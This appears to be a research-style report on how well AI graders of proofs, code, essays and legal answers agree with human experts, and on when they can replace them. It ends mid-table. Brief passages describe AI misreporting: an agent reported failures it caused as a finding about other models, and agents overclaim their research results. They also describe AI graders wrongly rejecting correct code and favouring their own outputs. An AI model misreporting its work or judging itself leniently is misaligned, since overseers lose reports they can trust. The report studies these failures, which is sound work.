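If a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so deciding whether the proof is correct doesn't require a learned grader. Requiring formal proofs used to severely limit how many problems models could solve. In 2025, *The Open Proof Corpus* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved almost 83% of a sample of problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The best openly available formal system solved less than 19% of the benchmark. A private system, Seed-Prover, had already reached 50% by then, and formal systems have improved a great deal since.

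Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the mathematician meant. For example, the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two can be stated as "for every natural number N, there is a natural number p such that p > N and both p and p + 2 are prime." If someone instead writes "if p > N, then both p and p + 2 are prime" for the condition on p, then p = 0 satisfies it for every N, because 0 is never greater than N. Lean would accept a very short proof of this statement, although the real conjecture is much harder to prove. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

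A formal proof can be thousands of lines long and give a reader no idea why the theorem is true. Judging whether an explanation is clear still takes a person or a learned grader. A grader's agreement with experts about correctness is not evidence that it can judge clarity.

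## What a grade of code quality should measure

A grade for a code change could mean that the change works, or that the project's maintainers would accept it. Suppose a calendar program crashes when someone enters 30 February. A patch that makes the program ignore every error would stop the crash and pass a test that enters that date. A maintainer would reject the patch because it would also hide errors that people need to see. A patch can also work correctly and still not be ready to merge, like the wordy string function described earlier.

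Tests cover only the parts of code quality that someone thought to test. Developers want a learned grader to cover the rest, so it matters how much the tests miss.

### What passing the tests leaves out

METR's study of maintainers measured this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each issue, and an automated grader runs tests on the patch. METR used patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It recruited four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues.

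The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. They could not use the projects' usual automatic checks, because the patches applied to old versions of the code. METR also told them not to mark patches down for not including tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

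The main results use 265 AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. This assumption seems reasonable, because in a separate check of 31 failing patches for 27 issues, a valid patch had failed for only one issue.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% becomes 50%. This reduced the average gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and about 23% were acceptable to maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment.

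The adjustment is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's intervals do not account for this. The true acceptance rate for merged patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. There is clearly a gap, but the standard error understates the uncertainty about its size.

Missing finishing touches don't fully explain the gap either. METR repeated the analysis with an easier standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the models' scores were still roughly half of their test-based scores.

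Maintainers rejected some patches for not properly fixing the issue, some for breaking other code, and some for poor code quality, such as wordiness or departures from the project's standards. The tests had therefore missed faults in what the code does as well as in how it is written. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many failed on code quality instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

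METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when tests graded the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR is confident that grading by tests greatly overstates this length, but less confident about the exact figures.

The study covers only one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and maintainers may have recognised some of the merged patches. The models had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell how much of that gap reflects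 the project's standards and how much reflects the reviewer's strictness. Newer models may do better, though there is weak evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores.

The automated grader in this study was a test suite, so the results show how much a learned grader would have to add, but not whether it could. To match METR's maintainers, a learned grader would have to reject roughly half of the patches that already pass the tests. The maintainers' decisions would also be an unreliable target, since they accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, all of which the projects themselves had accepted. Their estimates of progress might be a steadier target, since the human patches averaged about 90% on that measure.

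### Can a learned grader tell whether code works?

Because tests miss some functional faults, a learned grader has to judge correctness as well as style. Older models were bad at judging correctness. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and some by the same eight models. The graders saw a description of what each function should do, but no correct solution. Their judgments were compared with whether the function passed its tests, so the results measure agreement with tests, not with experts.

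GPT-4-turbo was the best grader overall, but with the prompt the study selected, its kappa was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests and rejected more than half of the Python functions that passed.

The tests were not a perfect standard either. Before starting, Crupi and colleagues removed 26 of the 230 Java problems because a function that did nothing useful could pass the tests, and another 20 because the benchmark's own solution failed. They then examined a sample of the mistakes made by all eight graders. Among the cases where a grader had accepted a failing function, 37% were due to a bug it had missed, but 27% were due to an ambiguous description, which would make the right verdict unclear to a person too.

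Newer models do far better, at least on short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 424 correct and 612 buggy programs in Python and Java. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones, which gives a kappa of about 0.90.

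The two studies are not directly comparable. Many functions in Crupi and colleagues' earlier study depended on other code in a larger project, although the results were similar for those that did not. Farrag's programs are short and self-contained, and come from well-known benchmarks that the models may have seen in training. Neither study tested whether models can judge how a change will affect a large body of existing code, which a maintainer usually has to do.

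Many of the graders' apparent mistakes in Farrag's study were errors in the labels. Farrag ran further checks, mainly on programs the graders had rejected, and found that 79 programs labelled correct failed on valid inputs. Some gave wrong results for very large numbers. In one round, which found 39 defective programs, a grader had already identified the defect in 29. With corrected labels, the rate of wrongly rejected programs fell from 10.6% to 3.7%. The 3.7% figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag did not search as hard for defects in programs the graders had accepted.

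Measuring a code grader against a test suite can count a correct judgment as an error, just as measuring a proof grader against experts can when the grader finds a fault that they missed. Checking a sample of the disagreements by hand would show how often this happens.

### What asking for an explanation and a fix does

Developers often want a grader to explain its verdict and suggest a repair. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a function meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It showed that the call for 35 and 21 led to a call for 14 and 21, and that the next call would repeat the same numbers. It then suggested a fix that passed the tests. A developer can check that explanation and fix much more easily than a bare "no".

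Jin and Chen found that asking models for explanations and fixes made them reject many more correct programs. Farrag later repeated the study with newer models and better-checked labels, using three of the original prompts.

| Prompt | Correct programs rejected | Correct programs rejected, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| Verdict and explanation | 14.0% | – |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 16.0% | 5.9% |

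All six models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain and fix the code. Under the original study's scoring, the average for these newer models rose from 14.9% to 20.3%, a much smaller increase than the original study's rise from 41.9% to 60.7%. The share of buggy programs accepted hardly changed, falling from 1.0% to 0.8%, so the longer prompt mostly made the graders stricter without making them better at catching bugs. They may have become stricter because a request for a fix implies that the code has a bug.

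A developer who validates a grader on verdicts alone and then asks it for feedback should measure its agreement with experts again, just as they should after changing the grading scale.

In return, the developer gets fixes and explanations that are quite valuable. When the graders correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests, or 85.1% on the two most thorough test suites. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the actual defect. The proof graders' explanations did much worse. However, each of these programs had a known bug, which is easier to point to than a gap in a long argument, and no person checked the explanations.

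Suggested fixes can also break correct code. Of the fixes suggested for programs that still counted as correct after the extra checks, 28.9% failed the tests or did not run, although the interval is wide (14% to 44%). If 10% of submissions are buggy, Farrag's corrected rates imply that about a third of rejected submissions would be correct. Developers should therefore check that the reported fault is real before they apply the fix.

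Letting a grader run code does not necessarily solve this. Farrag let a coding agent run Python while reviewing 300 of the programs. It caught every buggy program but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones, about twice the six models' average on the same benchmark. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it ran commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which did not test its complaint about the original. The agent used a different model from the six graders, so its strictness may not come from its ability to run code.

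### Rules and taste

A maintainer also cares whether code follows the project's rules and whether it is pleasant to work with. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) graded both. AI agents had to build 20 whole programs, mostly in C++, such as a bookstore management system. Tests made up 80% of each score and a code review made up the other 20%.

Simple scripts checked rules that are easy to state exactly, such as which standard libraries a program may use. A language model checked rules that need some interpretation, such as the bookstore task's requirement that the program not keep its main data permanently in memory. The model also scored the code's readability.

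Lu and colleagues compared the model's judgments with those of several human annotators. In 85.2% of cases, the model agreed with the majority of annotators about whether a submission broke a rule, with a kappa of 0.710. They describe the model's scores for readability and organisation as strongly correlated with the average human score. They do not say how many submissions or annotators the comparison covered, so the precision of these figures is unclear.

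The kappa and the accuracy together imply chance agreement of about 49%, which suggests that neither verdict was rare in the sample. Violations may be rarer in normal use, which could lower kappa.

The two parts of the score can rank models differently. With the same agent software, GPT-5 scored 72 on tests and 73 on code review, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66 and 86. GPT-5 came out slightly ahead overall because tests counted for 80% of the score. If they had counted for less than about 68%, Claude would have been ahead. We cannot determine from a grader's agreement with people how much each part should count.

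Rules are easier to grade than taste because the criterion does not depend on who is reading. Two reviewers who know that a program may not keep its main data in memory will usually agree on whether it does. Whether code is readable depends on what the reader already knows and what the rest of the project looks like. Reviewers also differ in how much awkwardness they will tolerate before asking for changes. These differences limit how closely any grader can agree with reviewers. In the study of Java assignments described earlier, people's agreement was poor for correctness and even lower for readability.

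Crupi and colleagues also tested judgments of different qualities in one study. Nine people with programming experience rated 1,163 short descriptions of what a function does. Three of them rated each description from 1 to 5. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, first among the people and then between GPT-4-turbo and their median rating.

| Quality of the description | People, Java | GPT-4-turbo, Java | People, Python | GPT-4-turbo, Python |
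|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers what the code does | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Concise | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Fluent and understandable | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Both the people and the model agreed most about whether a description covered what the code does, which a reader can check against the code. Some of the difference may be statistical, because nearly all the Java descriptions were concise, with average ratings between 4.45 and 4.92 for each source, and alpha tends to be low when the descriptions being rated differ little. The ratings are also of descriptions of code, so they do not show that GPT-4-turbo could judge the style of the code itself.

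Meta tried to teach a grader developers' preferences directly. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model reads a code change and lists possible problems, and a second grades each problem from 0 to 10. The system then hides the problems with low scores. Developers supplied training data for the grader by voting comments on about 1,500 code changes up or down and writing critiques of those comments.

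In a test on 200 reviews, half voted up and half voted down, the trained grader matched the developers' votes 62% of the time. The same model without this training matched them 56% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. The difference between the two models is 12 reviews, so the improvement may be partly luck. A down vote is also ambiguous, since it might mean that the comment is wrong or that it is right but not worth acting on.

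The grader was still part of a useful filter. On a separate test set, 13.5% of the problems the first model listed matched ones engineers had confirmed. After the grader and some hand-written rules filtered the list, 78.2% of the remaining problems did. But the share of confirmed problems that the system found fell from 9.3% to 1.2%. These figures imply a test set of about 190 confirmed problems, so the filtered system found only two or three of them per run, and the 78.2% is based on very few cases. The grader's effect also can't be separated from that of the rules.

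Wong and colleagues accepted this tradeoff because developers mind false alarms more than missed problems. Meta has made the system available to more than 5,000 engineers, and about 60% of their votes on its comments are positive. This is good evidence that many comments are helpful, but it does not show that the grader could be used to decide which changes to merge, because it grades comments about code and the system does not comment on most problems.

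A team can make grading more reliable by turning some of its taste into rules, such as "use the project's existing functions where they do the job". But the grader then measures only whether a change follows those rules. Maintainers could still refuse a change that satisfies every rule, so a kappa of 0.71 on rules is not evidence that a grader can predict what they will accept.

### Verdicts that change when the code does not

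A valid grade should stay the same when someone renames a variable. Crupi and colleagues tested this with 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted. They rewrote each one without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. It also rejected at least 88% of the versions with a planted bug, but some of those rejections probably came from the same instability rather than from finding the bug.

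They also found that the graders underrated human-written code, while GPT-4-turbo favoured its own code only slightly. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of all the Java functions that pass their tests, but only 53% of the human-written ones, all of which pass. The human-written set includes solutions to hard problems that the models failed to solve, so the difference may come from the difficulty of the problems rather than from who wrote the code.

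Claims that accompany the code can have larger effects. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave graders pairs of answers to programming tasks, one correct and one incorrect according to tests. They left the answers unchanged but added a note to the prompt about how the two differed. One note called the first answer a refined version, edited for clarity and correctness, and the second the original draft. Another said the first answer had a confident tone and the second a hesitant one. The table shows how often two small open models chose the correct answer.

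| Grader and note | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, first answer "refined" | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first answer "confident" | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |

The notes made both models more likely to choose the first answer, which raised accuracy when that answer was correct and lowered it when it was not. Average accuracy hardly changed, so reporting only the average would hide the effect. The most dramatic result, from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, is less alarming than it looks because that model was barely better than guessing even without a note.

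Zhao and colleagues found that notes also affected a stronger grader, a GPT model, which chose the correct unit test 77.5% of the time without a note. This fell to 61.0% with a note that the correct answer included rich formatting and trivia, and rose to 84.4% with a note that its tone was confident. The correct answer always came first in these runs, so the increase probably reflects a bias towards the answer with the favourable note, not better judgment. The notes usually had larger effects on hard problems, where the code itself provided less evidence of which answer was correct.

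Some of these notes are relevant. If someone has really edited an answer for correctness, a sensible reviewer might expect it to be better. But the grader can't check the claim, and whoever writes a patch usually writes its description too. Teams can reduce this risk by removing such descriptions before grading, or by grading each patch with and without them and counting how many verdicts change. They can't always remove the whole description, because a maintainer needs to know what a patch is for.

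## Whether agreement carries over to new work

Developers usually validate a grader on a few hundred answers and then use it on thousands of others, often written by newer models for different tasks. Premise 4 is that the measured agreement also holds for these new answers. But a correlation describes only the sample it was measured on, and it can change with the author of the answers, the set of tasks or the version of the grader. It also may not hold when the grader is related to the author.

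### A new author

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested a grader on human and model answers to the same German law cases. German law students learn to write exam answers that first state a legal rule, then define its elements, match each element to the facts, and finally give the result. A fluent answer can skip the matching step and still look complete.

The grader, GPT-5.4-mini, had a reference solution and scored each answer on ten criteria. To check the grader, Nagl and colleagues took 15 new cases with three answers each: one by a person, one by a person with AI help, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each answer independently.

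| | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with reviewers, overall score | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Correlation with reviewers, correctness of the result | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Reviewers the grader could replace | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The last row comes from a test of whether the grader's scores are about as close to other people's scores as those of the reviewer it replaced. The right-hand column matters more because Nagl and colleagues use the grader mainly to rank models. Checking only human-written answers would have made the grader look better suited to ranking models than it is.

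But with only 15 model-written answers, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.16 to 0.86, so the drop could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a real fall from 0.76 to 0.62 would take about 220 answers of each kind. The replacement test is just as uncertain, with an interval of 0.15 to 0.95 around the grader's success rate of 0.60. Each reviewer graded between 7 and 21 answers, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100. The test is also harder to pass on model-written answers, even for an equally good grader, because there were fewer of them than human-written ones.

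The success rate fell for all six graders that Nagl and colleagues tried, so a quirk of GPT-5.4-mini is an unlikely cause. But all six graded the same few answers, so their results are not independent. The rate may have fallen because the graders disagreed with reviewers about answers that used a different method from the reference solution.

Different models also make different mistakes. The strongest models sometimes wrote more than 2,000 words and still earned at most half marks for applying the law to the facts, while open models more often argued from the wrong legal rules. A grader that detects one of these faults may miss the other. Fiedler's graders, for instance, were much better at judging one model's answers than another's. A grader validated on last year's models therefore needs to be checked again on newer ones.

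### A new set of tasks

Grayzel's three cheap proof graders ranked in opposite orders on two benchmarks. The table shows how often each matched the experts' pass or fail decisions.

| Grader | DeepMind benchmark, sample of 200 | DeepMind benchmark, all 1,000 | ProofBench, 435 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 87.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 80.1% | 90.3% |

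Gemma was clearly the worst of the three on the full DeepMind benchmark but came first on ProofBench. Its lead over DeepSeek on ProofBench is only 11 proofs, which could be luck, but its seven-point deficit on the DeepMind benchmark did not carry over.

The shift in agreement comes from changes in the graders' error rates, not from a different mix of good and bad proofs. If Gemma had kept its error rates from the DeepMind benchmark, it would have agreed with the experts on about 77% of ProofBench instead of 90%. Gemma passed 28% of the bad proofs in the DeepMind benchmark and 8% of those in ProofBench. DeepSeek, the strictest of the three graders, rejected 19% of the good proofs in the DeepMind benchmark and 39% of those in ProofBench. All three accepted smaller shares of both good and bad proofs on ProofBench, which helped the most lenient grader and hurt the strictest. Readers can use a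 grader's published error rates to adjust for their own mix of good and bad work only if those rates hold for their tasks.

The leader also changed within the DeepMind benchmark. GPT-OSS came first on the sample of 200 proofs, partly by luck, because that result was the best of its four runs on them. Averaged over the four runs, it agreed with the experts 85.1% of the time and DeepSeek 88.1%. Grayzel concludes that 200 proofs are too few to separate the leading graders. Some of the variation between runs may have occurred because the service that supplied the models sent requests to a changing set of outside hosts.

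### A new version of the grader

A grader can change without its name changing, because some providers use one name for whichever version is current. Sunkavalli's audit of essay grading compared five pairs of older and newer models. Four pairs were successive versions within one family, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and the fifth was Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. In all five, the average mark shifted by more than chance could explain, in one case by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched models between two years could conclude that its students' writing had got much worse when only the grader had changed.

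In four of the five cases, agreement with human marks changed along with the marks themselves, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same. Measuring agreement again after an upgrade will therefore often reveal a problem.

Teams can also compare the two versions without new human marks by having both mark the same fixed set of essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. This comparison doesn't show which version is closer to the experts. Teams also need to save the old version's marks, because they may lose access to it. During the study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones.

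Rewording the instructions can have a similar effect. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same for Portuguese essays (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed considerably for English ones (0.56).

### A grader related to the author

When a model grades its own work, either favouritism or a shared blind spot can raise the score. Suppose a model writes a proof that relies on a false lemma and then grades the proof. It might pass the proof out of favouritism, because the style is familiar, even though it would fail another author's proof with the same flaw. Or it might have a shared blind spot, where whatever led it to use the lemma also keeps it from recognising that the lemma is false. It would then accept the lemma from any author.

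A reader's comment on *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a forum post about an early study, explains why a model is likely to miss errors in its own answers. Grading partly means answering the question again and comparing the results. Two runs of the same model tend to give the same answer, so the grader tends to mark the answer right, even when it is wrong.

Favouritism raises the scores of good and bad work alike, so it does the most damage when people compare authors. Removing the author's name may reduce favouritism but does nothing about blind spots, which raise the scores only of flawed work and do the most damage when people rely on the grader to find errors.

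Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) examines this possibility using questions with known answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of roughly equal quality. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Yang and colleagues then measured how often each model chose its own answer from an equal pair, and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that did not involve its own answers.

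More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and some were more biased. Changing the prompt so that the model compared the answers on one quality at a time, instead of overall, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. This is a useful improvement, but most of the bias remained.

The result depends on whether the pairs were equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on about half of the answers, so some "equal" pairs probably contained a better answer. On deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the equal or unequal labels for 79.8% of pairs. The method also does not fully separate a model's favouritism towards its own answers from its failure to notice their errors. If a model misses the error in its own answer but notices a different error in the other answer, it will choose its own, and the method counts this as self-preference.

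Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which either favouritism or blind spots could explain.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so severely that 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If it had graded its own report, it might well have made the same mistake again, so this kind of error could become a blind spot shared by the models that write reports and the models that grade them.

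A grader can be related to the model it grades without being the same model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both a model's writing style and the data from the later stages of its training affect self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a related problem, preference leakage. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. If that other model, or a relative of it, later grades the trained model, it may reward features that the trained model learned from that text. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders may not know that the grader and the trained model are related.

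### Claude's ratings of its own share of research

Anthropic has used its model Claude to estimate how much of the company's research Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of this research in August. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised.

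IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The report mentions no comparison between these ratings and ratings by people.

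The measured share of work led by Claude is sensitive to where the rater draws the line between leading and collaborating. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaborative or above, so about two thirds was collaborative but not led by Claude. If the rater had wrongly rated a tenth of the truly collaborative work as led by Claude, the true share led by Claude would be about 19%. The rater could also have rated work led by Claude as collaborative, which would make the true share higher than measured. An error of this kind would not explain the whole rise from under 1% in February, as long as the same version of the rater produced both figures.

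There is some reason not to rely on AI for this kind of assessment. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that agents asked to discover a new training technique achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a technique that people had designed. They warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data to monitor these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses a different question, how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 26% would be fairly simple to check directly. The engineers responsible for a random sample of tasks could rate them without seeing Claude's ratings, and Anthropic could publish the agreement and average difference between the two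 sets of ratings.

### Work that experts cannot judge

The engineers can check Claude's ratings because they know how the work was done. The hardest case for premise 4 is work that no available expert can judge reliably, such as a proof too long or difficult for anyone to follow. Researchers can still calculate a correlation between the grader's ratings and the experts' ratings, but that correlation no longer measures how well the grader judges quality.

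Suppose a model writes 200 proofs, half of them valid, and experts accept all the valid ones but miss the errors in 40 of the invalid ones. A grader that misses the same 40 errors agrees with the experts on all 200 proofs. A grader that makes no mistakes agrees with them on only 160, or 80%. Anyone who chose the grader with the higher agreement would pick the worse one. Correcting for noise in the ratings does not help, because the experts all miss the same errors.

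Experts can recover some of this information by looking at the disagreements. Confirming an error is often easier than finding it, so when a grader points to a specific faulty step, experts may be able to check it. In Farrag's study of code, the graders had already identified the defect in many programs that were wrongly labelled correct. But this method can't reveal errors that the grader and the experts both miss, and an expert who doesn't understand the step may not be able to settle the disagreement.

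Another option is to measure agreement on easier work and assume it holds for harder work. Researchers can test this assumption only up to the limit of the experts' ability, for example by checking whether agreement falls as problems get harder. Kong and colleagues found that models that prove more theorems also reject more invalid proofs. This gives a reason to doubt the assumption, since the grader may also reach the limit of its ability.

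Researchers can test a grader on work that experts can't assess by reading, if a formal proof or an experiment can settle whether the work is correct. This doesn't test how well the grader judges qualities such as clarity.

### Fresh samples, other graders and planted errors

Where experts can judge the work, the most direct remedy is to have them grade a fresh random sample whenever the authors, tasks or grader change. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human marks were enough to correct most of a grader's average bias. In the worst case, this reduced the false decline of 133 points to almost nothing. It did not fix the differences between the grader's marks and human marks on particular essays. Estimating a correlation precisely takes a larger sample. Even with 100 fresh answers, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.58 to 0.79.

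Using a grader from another model family should reduce favouritism, but the new grader may still miss the same errors. Grayzel's three graders came from different developers and still passed many of the same bad proofs. Their majority vote did not beat the best single grader on either the sample of 200 or the full benchmark. Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 models with each of six graders, and the other five rankings correlated with the original at 0.92 to 0.97. This makes it less likely that one developer's grader was favouring its own models. But all six graders also did worse on the replacement test with model-written answers, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they don't share errors.

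Researchers can test a grader without relying on experts to find the faults by planting errors themselves, as Ospanov and colleagues did in olympiad proofs. They can also vary one thing at a time. *do llms have opinions about other llms and do they act on*, an online post, describes an experiment with pairs of clean and buggy Python programs. A model reviews each program and decides whether to merge it or test it further, and only the name of the supposed author changes. Any consistent difference in its decisions must then come from the name. This design isolates favouritism based on the author's name, but it doesn't test whether the model favours a familiar style.

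The main weakness of planted errors is that somebody has to think of them, so even those that graders find hard to spot may differ from the errors a new model makes by itself. When the work is beyond the experts' ability, nobody can be sure that the original was correct either. A grader that misses a planted error in such work, such as a sign error in a proof, is clearly unreliable, but one that finds every planted error may still miss a subtle mistake that was already in the original.

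## How much agreement is enough to replace experts

After developers measure a grader's agreement with experts on the right kind of work, they must decide whether the agreement is high enough to stop asking the experts. Some set a fixed threshold, and others compare the grader with individual experts. A third option is to keep some of the experts and use the grader to reduce the number of ratings they need to provide.

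### Fixed thresholds

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models against two thresholds. The models and three people scored how well 1,994 answers matched reference answers. A model first needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, a conventional cutoff for a "very strong" correlation. Han and colleagues then averaged the model's kappas with the three people and counted the model as human-like if this average was within one standard deviation of the average kappa between the people themselves.

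Of the 54 models, 36 passed the correlation threshold, and 27 of those also did well enough on kappa. Of the 27, 23 were human-like, and the other 4 agreed with people more than one standard deviation better than people agreed with each other. The nine that fell short on kappa had "very strong" correlations but matched people's actual scores less well than people matched each other's.

The kappa threshold adapts to how much people agree on the task, but its standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. Small changes in the human average can also greatly change how many models pass. Han and colleagues report an average human kappa of 0.801, yet a model with a kappa of 0.780 came out almost exactly average, so the test seems to have used a human average of about 0.78. With 0.801, only about half of the 27 models would have passed.

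Requiring a correlation of 0.80 would also rule out many graders that people already use. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, 13 of which reported usable correlations with experts. These ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69, so at least seven of the 13 graders would fail. Some of the low correlations come from subjective tasks such as rating counselling responses, where experts may disagree so much that the ceiling is below 0.80.

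The result can also depend on how a study combines its experts' opinions. One grader in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

### Why the threshold depends on costs

No statistic can show how much agreement is enough, because that depends on what each kind of error costs. Relying on the grader alone makes sense if

(wrong accepts × cost of each) + (wrong rejects × cost of each) < cost of expert review

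where expert review includes the cost of the experts' own mistakes.

The grader in the earlier patch example had a kappa of 0.57. Out of 100 patches, it wrongly accepted 10 and wrongly rejected 5. Suppose a bad patch takes 10 hours to find and repair after merging, and a wrongly rejected patch wastes one hour. The grader's errors then take up 105 hours. If experts can review a patch in half an hour and make no mistakes, they need 50 hours for all 100 patches, so the team should keep them. But if a bad patch takes only two hours to find and repair, the errors of the same grader, with the same kappa, take up 25 hours, and the team should use the grader.

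Swapping the two error counts would also leave kappa unchanged, but it would reduce the total time lost from 105 hours to 60, using the original hours per error.

Ranking models can require extremely high agreement with experts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader that agrees with experts on 85% of a model's answers can overstate or understate that model's score by up to 15 percentage points. It might overstate one model's score and understate another's, so 85% agreement guarantees the right order only if the models are more than 30 points apart. Guaranteeing the order of two models about two points apart would take more than 99% agreement on each. This is the worst case, and a grader whose errors affect all models equally would rank them correctly with much lower agreement. But a developer cannot tell from the agreement rate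 alone which kind of grader they have.

### Comparing the grader with each expert

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the grader with the people it would replace. Nagl and colleagues used this test on their law grader. It needs at least three people who rate the same items, and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

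1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, check whether the grader's rating or that person's rating is closer to the ratings of the remaining people.
3. Count how often the grader is at least as close as the person, and how often the person is at least as close as the grader. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a margin from the person's share, because the grader is cheaper. The grader beats this person if its share is still higher by more than chance could explain.
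5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose experts A, B and C give a proof 6, 7 and 3 points, and the grader gives it 6. If we leave out C, the remaining scores are 6 and 7, and the grader's 6 is closer to them than C's 3. If we leave out B, the remaining scores are 6 and 3, and the grader's 6 is again closer than B's 7. If we leave out A, the grader ties with A, because both gave 6.

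Over 100 proofs, the results might look like this:

| Expert left out | Grader closer | Expert closer | Tied | Does the grader win with a margin of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
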